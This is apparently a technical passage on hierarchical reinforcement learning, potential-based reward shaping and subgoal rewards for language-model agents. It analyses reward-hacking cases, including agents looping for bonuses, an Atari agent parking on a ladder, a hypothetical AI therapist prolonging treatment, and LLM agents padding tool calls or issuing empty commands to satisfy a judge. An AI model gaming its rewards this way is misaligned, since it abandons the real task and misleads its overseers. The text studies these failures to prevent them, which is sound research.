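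Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined this more systematically in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* Their tasks required a simulated four-legged robot to walk through mazes or push blocks. They mainly studied HIRO, a two-level method from 2018. Its upper module sets a target position every ten steps, and its lower module receives a larger reward the closer it gets. HIRO did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

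Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent alongside HIRO, taking 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. It did about as well as HIRO on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. The ordinary agent could therefore learn these tasks without subgoals once it had good experience.

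They also built two agents that explored in a similar way without a hierarchy. One alternated between a policy trained on the task reward and a policy trained to reach random positions. The other switched between five policies, all trained on the task reward alone. Each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks.

The agent with random positions had a subgoal reward, but it did not choose subgoals for their usefulness to the task. The agent with five policies had no subgoals. On these tasks, then, the subgoal reward mainly helped by making the robot act consistently for long enough to reach new places.

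Keeping the modules apart had one lasting benefit. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged the goal-reaching and task networks into one. They also note that they tested only a few designs and tasks, and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer its skills to new tasks. Dayan and Hinton's experiment with a moved goal suggests that it can.

However, exploration can't fully explain why hierarchies help. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchies also do better when a program learns only from a fixed set of recordings and so cannot explore. On one large maze, a leading hierarchical method succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while a comparable method without a hierarchy succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

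One reason is that nearby goals give a clearer signal. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. When the goal is ten steps away, getting one step closer raises the value by about 0.009. When it is 500 steps away, one step adds only about 0.00007, which small errors in the estimates can easily hide. Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by using subgoals only to judge which actions were good, and success rose from 16 to 55 per cent. They attribute the rest of the gap to the recordings, which contain many more examples of good actions for nearby goals than for distant ones.

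Their own method uses subgoals only in training. It first trains a policy to reach nearby subgoals, and then trains a second policy, which receives only the final goal, to imitate the first. The second policy matched or beat the hierarchical method on most of 20 sets of recordings. With a humanoid robot in the largest maze, it succeeded 35 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent. (In the largest maze with images as input, both did badly, at 10 and 6 per cent, while another method without a hierarchy reached 47.)

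This method uses subgoals only during training. The finished program doesn't choose or receive subgoals, although its behaviour is partly copied from a policy that did. An observer who saw it head for a doorway might still say that it was trying to reach the doorway.

### Orders that the lower module can't carry out

A separate subgoal reward also creates a problem when the upper module chooses subgoals that the lower module can't reach, a difficulty that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, singles out. In h-DQN, the critic never gives a reward if the goal is unreachable, so the controller has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a more common arrangement, in which the lower module loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from the subgoal. A robot sent to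 a point behind a wall could then get the most reward by standing against the wall.

The upper module has to learn from such failures, or at least avoid learning the wrong thing. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned nothing from orders that the agent had not carried out. Many later systems relabel the order instead. If the order was to reach one place and the robot ended up in another, the program may record the second place as the order. HIRO picks the order that makes the robot's recorded actions most likely, given how the lower module behaves now. This keeps old records usable while the lower module is still changing.

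Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, argue that relabelling is harmful at the upper level because it makes missed subgoals look like successes, so the upper module keeps choosing subgoals that the robot can't reach. In their system, a missed subgoal ends the attempt, and the program records a return of zero for it. If the robot passed some waypoints before failing, the program separately credits the last one with the reward earned up to that point.

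This system did better than the alternatives across nine long tasks. In one, a robot learned to collect two required keys before going to its destination, with only three decisions by the upper module. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the strict rule with relabelling, the system failed to learn that task at all.

But the strict rule lets success at the subgoal directly affect the upper module's values. Suppose an easy subgoal always works and leads to 6 points. A harder one works half the time and leads to 10 points, and when it fails the robot can still go on to earn 4. In the original task, the harder subgoal is worth 7 points on average. The strict rule counts a failure as zero, where MAXQ would count the 4 points, so the harder subgoal is worth only 5 and the upper module chooses the easy one. Hwang and colleagues note that their rule can make the agent too cautious about exploring,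 and add a separate exploration policy to compensate.

*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) also steers the upper module towards subgoals that the lower module can reach reliably. In its example, a robot might squeeze through a narrow doorway but is more likely to reach a nearby junction, so the upper module should prefer the junction. The program predicts how much the robot's final position will vary for each subgoal, and penalises the upper module for choosing subgoals with high variation. The penalty uses potential-based shaping, which is meant to leave the best policy unchanged.

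The new method's clearest gain came in a task where the robot has to push a block into a gap and use it as a bridge. It succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for HIRO. In the other two tasks, the differences from the best older method were small compared with the variation between runs.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, point out that after relabelling, the upper module learns about the new order but gets no direct information about the one it gave. Their method estimates how much task reward the original order would bring with the current lower module. It succeeded 32.8 per cent of the time in the same bridge task, compared with 9.6 per cent for their version of HIRO. When the task was to push a block out of the way, the improvement from 0 to 14 per cent could have been due to chance.

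They also give an example of why reaching a subgoal is not enough. Two lower-level policies might reach the same place, but one collects 1 point of task reward on the way and the other collects 10. A lower module rewarded only for its position gets the same reward for both policies, so the upper module has to learn the difference. With this method, unlike the strict rule, the upper module's values estimate only task reward.

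### The controller and the whole agent

The controller in h-DQN has a clearer standard of success than most MAXQ subtasks, because only the critic's reward determines how well it has done. Reaching a ladder is a success for the agent as a whole only if it leads to points.

When the subgoal conflicts with the task, the controller always follows the subgoal, as with the gem. The meta-controller can correct this only by choosing a different goal. If the gem is on its list of goals, it can send the controller there first. Otherwise, the agent will keep missing the gem, however accurately the meta-controller estimates the value of each goal on the list.

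The same agent would do badly if a goal became pointless halfway, because the meta-controller can't withdraw it. The controller keeps going until it reaches the goal or the game ends. Kulkarni and colleagues say that to play the whole game, the agent would need to be able to interrupt subtasks, among other things. Other designs limit the delay by updating goals on a fixed schedule. HIRO sets a new target every ten steps, and the Manager in FeUdal Networks sets a new direction at every step, although the last several directions still influence the Worker. These schedules give the lower module new instructions sooner, but they don't make the module itself any more responsive to the task.

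Removing the points for the key would have a similar effect to removing the delivery reward in MAXQ. The meta-controller would gradually stop choosing the key, but the controller would remain just as good at fetching it. This suggests that the whole agent pursues the key for the points, while the controller pursues whatever goal it receives.

Control over the goal is also divided. The controller can't refuse or revise a goal, and the meta-controller can choose only from the list that the object detector supplies. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a mid-level manager can't refuse an order to move the agent south, but it sets the orders for the level below and can replace them when they don't get the agent there.

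## Subgoal bonuses added to the reward of the whole agent

In many agents, a single policy chooses every action, and the designer adds a bonus for each subgoal to the task reward. The agent maximises the total. If a bonus conflicts with the task, there is no upper level, with values that exclude the bonuses, to choose something else.

Suppose a taxi is next to its passenger and must pick the passenger up, drive one square and put them down, which takes three actions. The delivery earns 20 points and, for simplicity, there is no penalty for each action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery is worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2 points at the start.

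Now the designer adds a bonus of 10 for every pickup. Delivering straight away brings in 10 + 16.2 = 26.2 points. But if the taxi can let the passenger out anywhere, it could put them back on the kerb, pick them up again and carry on like that forever, for a total of

10 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.81² × 10 + … ≈ 52.6

The best policy for the combined reward therefore never delivers anyone. A bonus below 3.8 points would be harmless here, because delaying the delivery would lose more than another pickup gains. But the safe size depends on the delivery reward, the discount factor and the length of the loop, and in a larger task the designer may not know which loops are possible.

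### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the program could collect the reward on each lap.

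Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back add up to 2 − 1 = 1 point. An agent that keeps going back and forth will then eventually collect more than it could by finishing. If the designer also takes away 3 points for every move back, the pair adds up to 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without either change.

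*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a similar case from a boat-racing game. The boat was supposed to complete laps as fast as possible and got a reward for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented this. The paper also mentions the bicycle, but has it circling the goal instead of the starting point.

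### Rewarding changes in potential

Taking away 3 points for each move back is a special case of a general method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add certain rewards to any task without changing its best policies. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the task reward plus

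F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the taxi's potential is 10 whenever the passenger is aboard and 0 otherwise. The three steps of the job now look like this:

| Step | Task reward | Extra reward F | F, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Drive | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −0.9 |
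| Put down | 20 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −8.1 |

The extra rewards add up to zero, so the job is still worth 16.2 points. The pickup earns 9 points immediately, which gives the learner an early signal, but negative extra rewards fully cancel this bonus by the time the passenger gets out.

The taxi gains nothing by picking up the passenger and letting them out early, however often it repeats this. It gains 9 points for the pickup and loses 10 on the next step, which discounting reduces to 9. Driving around forever with the passenger aboard also gains nothing, because the discounted losses of 1 point per step add up to the 9 points gained.

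The same cancellation happens with any potential and any route. Over three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), and the potential of s₂ cancels in the same way. Only the two ends remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for a route of N steps as

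return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts in. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), so the best policy does not change.

### When the guarantee holds

Final states need care because the agent's actions can affect which one it reaches. In Grześ's example, an agent can end a task with a reward of either 100 or 0. The designer gives the good ending a potential of 10 and the bad one a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the bad one 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad ending for any discount factor γ above about 0.1.

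Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, even if the programmer cuts it off in an ordinary state after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. Without discounting, all the endings only need to have the same potential, which is why Klassen's row can have a potential of 9 at its only goal.

In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem requires every policy to reach an end state eventually. The discount factor in F must also match the one the agent uses to add up its rewards, or the potentials will not cancel.

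In general, the potential can depend on the state but not on the action. If it depends only on the state, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes what can go wrong when the potential also depends on the action. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to convert any extra reward into a potential of this kind. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group proposed an algorithm that instead shrinks the extra reward during training, so that by the end it no longer affects the best policy.

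The potentials don't have to be accurate, and they can change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both facts. Its potential estimates how close a state is to the goal, guided by a model that interprets images and text, and the program keeps improving this estimate as the agent learns.

The theorem concerns which policies are best but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed can depend on the choice of potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and concludes that it is still unclear how the speed of those changes affects the stability of learning.

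Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer can assume something about the environment. A small pickup bonus was safe in the taxi example only because we knew the size of the delivery reward and the length of the loop.

### A reward that works like a first guess

Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a state s by exactly Φ(s), so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best one. Abel and Ho define a goal as a ranking of policies. On their account, the shaped reward and the task reward express the same goal, and the 9 points the taxi earns for a pickup do not make pickups one of its goals.

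The best potential is the state's true value under the best policy. In the three-step job, the values are 16.2 before the pickup, 18 after it and 20 at the destination. With these as potentials, each correct action earns 0 in total:

| Action | Task reward + F |
|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 + 0.9 × 18 − 16.2 = 0 |
| Drive | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0 |
| Put down | 20 + 0 − 20 = 0 |

Waiting for one step before the pickup earns 0.9 × 16.2 − 16.2 = −1.62. Every mistake now loses points immediately, so the agent can choose well by looking only at the next reward. In practice, the potential is an estimate of these values.

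In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. He shows that, given the same experience, both make the same updates throughout learning. For a broad category of policies, their behaviour is also indistinguishable.

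For the taxi, the shaping reward for a pickup has the same effect as an initial guess that having a passenger aboard is worth 10 points more. We wouldn't call that guess a goal, because further learning would correct it if deliveries stopped earning anything, and a taxi that lost a point per action would then have no reason to fetch anyone. With a plain bonus of 10 points per pickup, the taxi would keep collecting passengers even then.

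### Keeping credit for a subgoal

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward shaping does not work well when the subgoal state has a high potential and every other state has a potential of zero. The agent loses the potential as soon as it leaves the subgoal, even if it leaves in the right direction.

In the taxi example, the potential stayed at 10 while the passenger was aboard, because the state records whether the taxi has a passenger. Klassen describes a larger example from the 1999 study. An agent on a grid must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the far corner, and the state includes the number of flags collected so far. With n flags collected, the potential is

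Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5) / 5 × t

where t is an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the corner. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises to −35, −25, −15 and −5 as the agent collects the flags. Each flag is therefore worth 10 points when the agent picks it up, and passing the same square again earns nothing.

Okudo and Yamada extend this to tasks in which the state has no such record. Their potential depends on the history of states the agent has visited and rises by a fixed amount with each subgoal reached. They prove that the best policy stays the same, since the potentials along a history cancel just as before. (Their proof adds up rewards over an endless run, so by Grześ's argument the potential would still have to return to zero when an attempt ends.)

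People with no expertise in subgoals suggested some for navigation tasks and for a robot that picks up an object. With these subgoals, an agent using the proposed shaping method learned more efficiently than one without shaping, one using the same method with random subgoals, and one whose shaping gave potential only to the subgoal states.

### Mistaking value for reward

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a state of higher value, whereas a plain bonus rewards it for being in such a state. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a reward function confuses a state's reward with its value, and so partly rewards a means as if it were an end.

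They consider agents that run forever and rank policies by the average reward per step. The true reward r expresses what the human wants for its own sake. The value V\* of a state is how much more than the average the best policy would collect in total after starting there. The agent maximises a proxy reward r̂, which *conflates* reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. The constants c and k allow for proxies that differ only in scale or by a fixed amount per step, which makes no difference to the ranking when every policy runs forever.

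Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The states are a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal ("terminal" here means final, not that the run ends). Suppose the terminal goal is worth M = 100 points and the chance ε of leaving the common state on any one move is 1 per cent:

| State | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" | Reward r | Value V\*, with the common state at 0 |
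|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | instrumental goal with probability 1%, otherwise no change | no change | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | terminal goal | no change | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | common | common | 100 | 99.0 |

The best policy always moves. Its average cycle lasts 102 steps, with 100 in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves out of the common state and then stays at the instrumental goal forever, losing a point on every step.

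Suppose the proxy gives 5 points at the instrumental goal instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. The full cycle earns 105 proxy points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore choose the worst policy, even though the proxy gives twenty times as many points for the terminal goal. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same result.

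By the formula, this proxy's degree of conflation is only about 6 per cent. The agent still follows the best policy at 1 per cent conflation, but it switches abruptly to the worst at just over 2 per cent.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns an average of −1, the lowest possible, if the terminal goal is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. This does not mean that slight conflation is harmful in every environment, or even for every M and ε in this one.

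The example is so sensitive for two reasons. The agent can't visit the most rewarding state often, because it must wait in the common state after each visit. But it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only as a route to another state.

### Changes in value and levels of value

Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem in the same three states. The proxy gave the agent 6 extra points for every step at the instrumental goal, raising −1 to 5. Suppose the designer instead gives that state a potential of 6 and the others a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent gains 6 points when it arrives, nothing while it stays and −6 when it leaves:

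| Reward the agent maximises | Average per step, full cycle | Average per step, staying |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Task reward + 6 for each step at the instrumental goal | 1.03 | 5 |
| Task reward + change in potential | 0.97 | −1 |

In the last row, an agent that stays collects the 6 points only once, so they add nothing to the average over an endless run. Even if the potential were the full value of each state, with 97.1 for the instrumental goal, the best policy would still be best. So rewarding the agent for increases in value leaves its goal unchanged, but rewarding it on every step for the value of its current state can replace that goal.

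The increases must cancel exactly, though. If the potential is the true value, the task reward plus F equals, on average, the *advantage* of the action, which is its value minus that of the best available action. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Knox and colleagues (2024), cited by Marklund and colleagues, noted that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies. But agents that maximised a learned approximation of it did poorly in a set of tasks.

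This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which holds even if the potential is wrong. A program that calculates F from a wrong potential still subtracts the same number it added, so the errors cancel around a loop. If a program instead estimates the advantage of each action directly, its errors may not cancel, and an agent could collect them repeatedly by going around the loop.

### How a learned reward can conflate the two

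Designers can cause conflation by adding bonuses for subgoals, but Marklund and colleagues concentrate on programs that learn a reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the program fits rewards that explain their preferences. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within the clips. But someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them for their health.

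In the three-state example, a person would prefer a clip that reaches the instrumental goal to one that stays in the common state, because the terminal goal comes next. The program uses only what happens in the clip, so it assigns reward to the instrumental goal itself.

If people judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, the learned reward can become the value function plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with unlimited data about single moves and enough comparisons to link all the states. In the example, the instrumental goal would then get about 97 points more than the common state, nearly as many as the terminal goal. With a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state, this learned reward leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

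Their main evidence from a more complex environment is a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. The game has both features of the three-state example. The agent can't return to the completed level, because the game ends there, but it can reach the top of the ladder any number of times.

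In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Sometimes it did jump but missed, which suggests that the learned reward also gave points for nearly catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues consider that a separate error.

The ladder is a convincing illustration, but it doesn't test the theorem. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. The second error in *Private Eye* also shows that a learned reward can go wrong in several ways at once, so an agent getting stuck at a subgoal doesn't establish that conflation is the cause.

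They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A program that learned its reward from therapists' transcripts might treat each short success as an end in itself. Since a cured patient would stop coming, the program could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

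### Why it helps to end the subtask

The h-DQN agent's goals in *Montezuma's Revenge* also included ladders, and its controller was rewarded for reaching them. The controller had no incentive to stay on a ladder, because the critic gives the reward once and the attempt then ends. Likewise, a MAXQ subtask receives its pseudo-reward only when it ends, and a reward-respecting option receives its stopping bonus only when it stops. None of them can get a second bonus by making a call last longer.

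Ending the subtask only prevents repetition within a single call. The parent could still call the subtask repeatedly, and whether it gains from this depends on its own values. If the taxi's Root task counted 10 points for every pickup, it could alternate between fetching the passenger and letting them out, and earn the same 52.6 points as before. MAXQ and h-DQN prevent this by leaving the subgoal reward out of the parent's values.

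Grześ's formula also shows why a pseudo-reward can change the aim of a subtask. When shaping the whole agent's reward, the designer sets the final potential to zero to remove the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which would otherwise favour some endings over others. Inside a subtask, the pseudo-reward is meant to favour some endings. The −100 for leaving the storeroom without the parcel acts as a final potential that the designer has kept on purpose.

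## Subgoal rewards in training language-model agents

Researchers who train language models to act as agents usually add any subgoal rewards to the whole agent's reward. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Billions of internal numbers, its *weights*, determine the probability of each possible next token. To make the model an agent, a program carries out the commands in its text, such as "open the fridge", and adds the results to the text the model receives next. That accumulated text is the state, the model's next message is the action, and the weights determine the policy.

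### One reward for a long attempt

In a common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets a score, which the program compares with the rest of the group:

relative score = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes all the tokens in an above-average attempt more likely and all the tokens in a below-average attempt less likely. If only the finished task earns a reward, the good steps in a failed attempt become less likely along with the bad ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing.

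*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two different failures that a single reward at the end of the task doesn't distinguish, because both score zero. In a simulated household, an agent that had to put two rolls of toilet paper in the toilet chose a bad subgoal. After placing the first roll, it set out to place the second, which it had not yet found. In a simulated laboratory, another agent had the sensible subgoal of putting a piece of wood in a blue box, but carried it out badly, repeating a command that did not work.

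The problem is probably worse on long tasks. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. Before training, a second model rated 17 per cent of the agent's steps on the longest type of task as good and 36 per cent as bad, compared with only 9 to 12 per cent as bad on the three shorter types. Training on the final result alone raised the score by 0.05 on the longest type and by at least 0.15 on each of the others. The mixture of good and bad steps may partly explain the smaller gain, although the longest tasks also required different editing skills.

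### Outcomes, milestones and steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the finished task. A *milestone reward* is given for reaching a particular condition along the way, such as opening the right web page, so it is a subgoal reward in the usual sense. A *step reward* is given for the quality of a single step, whether or not that step reaches a milestone, and usually comes from another language model acting as a judge. Many papers call both milestone and step rewards "process rewards".

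*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on agents that operate a phone. A language model drew the milestones from successful attempts and revised them when the agent found a better route. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reached a milestone earned milestone reward. In a failed attempt, every step earned a reward equal to the fraction of milestones the agent had reached, such as 0.5 for two out of four.

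Zheng and colleagues' larger agent completed 32.8 per cent of tasks before training. This rose to 36.2 per cent with step rewards, 39.7 per cent with outcome rewards and 44.0 per cent with milestone rewards added to the outcome reward. Removing the partial credit for failed attempts reduced performance more than any other change they tried. Milestones therefore seem to have helped mainly by letting the agent learn from its failures.

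### HIPIF: penalties instead of bonuses

HIPIF stands for "hierarchical planning and information folding". A single model chooses the subgoals and carries them out. After each action, it writes a short assessment of whether the current subgoal is complete. If it is, the model chooses a new subgoal and a first action towards it; otherwise, it chooses another action for the same subgoal. When a subgoal ends, the program "folds" the detailed history by replacing it with a brief record of the subgoal and its result.

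Completing the task earns 10 points and failing earns 0. The program also takes away 0.1 points from a step in any of these cases:

| What the penalty concerns | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Content of the subgoal | The subgoal names no object or place that exists in the environment |
| Content of the subgoal | The attempt succeeds, but this subgoal ended with an error such as "Nothing happens" |
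| Execution of the subgoal | The same action has the same result for the third time within one subgoal |
| Format | The message lacks the required labels |

The model receives no reward for reaching a subgoal. Diao and colleagues penalise only clear errors, which simple rules can detect, to save computation and make the model less likely to exploit the rewards. A bonus for completed subgoals would be especially easy to exploit here, because the model sets the subgoals and decides when they are complete. It could set trivial ones and declare them finished.

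Each step's score is the task reward for the whole attempt plus any penalties for that step. The program then works out relative scores across all the steps of all the attempts at the same task. To see the effect, suppose there are eight attempts of equal length and one step in ten gets a penalty:

| Step | Relative score if two attempts succeed | Relative score if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, no penalty | 1.73 | – |
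| Successful attempt, penalty | 1.71 | – |
| Failed attempt, no penalty | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| Failed attempt, penalty | −0.60 | −3.00 |

The subgoal penalties have the most effect when all the attempts fail. The task reward doesn't distinguish between them, so the penalties are the only differences between steps, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes them large. When some attempts succeed, the penalties hardly matter, and training even makes the flawed steps in a successful attempt more likely.

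Diao and colleagues tested HIPIF on household tasks (ALFWorld and VirtualHome) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). These are the percentages of tasks that a model with three billion weights completed:

| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIPIF | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Without the subgoal penalties | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Without the written assessments | 87.8 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
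| Without subgoals or folding | 73.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| GiGPO, the best comparison method without subgoals | 93.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |

The penalties added between 5 and 8 percentage points, and between 2 and 8 with a model of seven billion weights. But the subgoals and folding helped more than the penalties did. Even without the penalties, the smaller model did 11 to 16 points better than the version with no subgoals. The experiment does not separate the benefit of having subgoals from the benefit of a shorter history. (The ALFWorld results for the version without subgoals match those of two other methods exactly, in all six categories of task, so there may be a copying error. Plain GRPO scored almost the same, at 73.4.)

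The lead over GiGPO is only about three of the 134 test tasks on ALFWorld, but about 14 of 211 on ScienceWorld.

### Milestones on the web

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for progress towards subgoals. A large model divides each web task into subgoals, and a checker records when the agent completes them. A separate network, the *potential critic*, learns from these records to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the agent earns the task reward plus a multiple of the change in estimated progress.

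The training labels rise gradually between subgoals. In one example with three subgoals, the agent completes the last one at step 6 but still has to check its work and exit, which takes until step 9. The label reaches 1 only at step 9, so the agent has a reason to finish the task after completing its last subgoal.

An agent trained this way completed 43.0 per cent of 165 web tasks. The same model completed 35.1 per cent when trained with an earlier reinforcement learning method and 30.9 per cent when trained only to imitate demonstrations.

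Rewarding changes in progress resembles potential-based shaping, but Wang, Gooding and colleagues describe it as a practical variant that does not meet the strict conditions. (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) keeps the exact form, with a language model proposing the subgoals and scoring progress.)

Their checks also show that subgoals can diverge from the task. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79 per cent succeeded at the task, but only 60 per cent of successful attempts had completed every subgoal. The agent sometimes found another route, so a reward that required every subgoal would have counted against some successful attempts.

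### Collecting step rewards without finishing

The trailer-editing study is the clearest case of an agent receiving higher rewards for its steps while doing worse at its task. One model judged the steps and another judged the finished edit, except in tasks that a program could mark. Zhao and colleagues calculated a relative score for each step and added half of it to the relative score for the whole attempt. One version of the training kept this weight of one half for all 50 updates of the model. Another kept it for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten and left it at zero for the rest.

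| Training | Overall task score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Step reward at a fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Step reward reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of its allowance before handing in an edit. After about 30 updates, its step rewards were still rising while its outcome rewards fell. On one type of task, choosing which shots to include, its score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482 after.

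This could happen under the formula. Suppose an attempt is 0.4 standard deviations below average, but one of its steps is one standard deviation above the average step. The combined score is −0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so training makes that step more likely even though it belongs to a below-average attempt. HIPIF's small penalties could never have this effect in a group where some attempts succeed.

Rewarding milestones can go wrong in a similar way if a model judges whether the agent has reached them. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix software and rewarded it for completing the stages of a plan. Programs checked some of the conditions for each stage, and a language model judged the rest. The training also penalized pointless commands.

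Without that penalty, the agent learned to satisfy the judge with actions that changed nothing, such as printing text or repeating commands. Repeated commands rose by 66.8 per cent compared with the untrained model. The agent fixed 49.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 44.0 per cent for the untrained model and 56.0 per cent for the agent trained with the penalty. It was therefore exploiting the rewards while also improving at the task.

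Other designers limit when an intermediate reward counts. *OpenReward* (2025) describes an agent that earns rewards for tool use only if its final answer is correct. Removing this condition led to too much searching, while rewarding only the final answer led to too little. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step rewards is a primary cause of exploitation, because the agent gains from every extra well-rated step. It reports that valuing a step by the lowest reward still to come greatly reduces the problem, since extra steps can't raise that minimum.

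### One set of weights

h-DQN and MAXQ keep the subgoal reward out of the values that choose between subgoals, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* describes a similar division in more recent hierarchies.

The language-model agents described here have no such division. Training combines the subgoal or step reward with the task reward and uses the result to update the one model that chooses every action. GRPO doesn't learn a value function, so the agent has no separate values, unaffected by the subgoal reward, that it could use to drop a subgoal that was no longer worthwhile. The web agent is a partial exception because one critic estimates progress and another the chance of completing the task, but both affect the training of a single policy.

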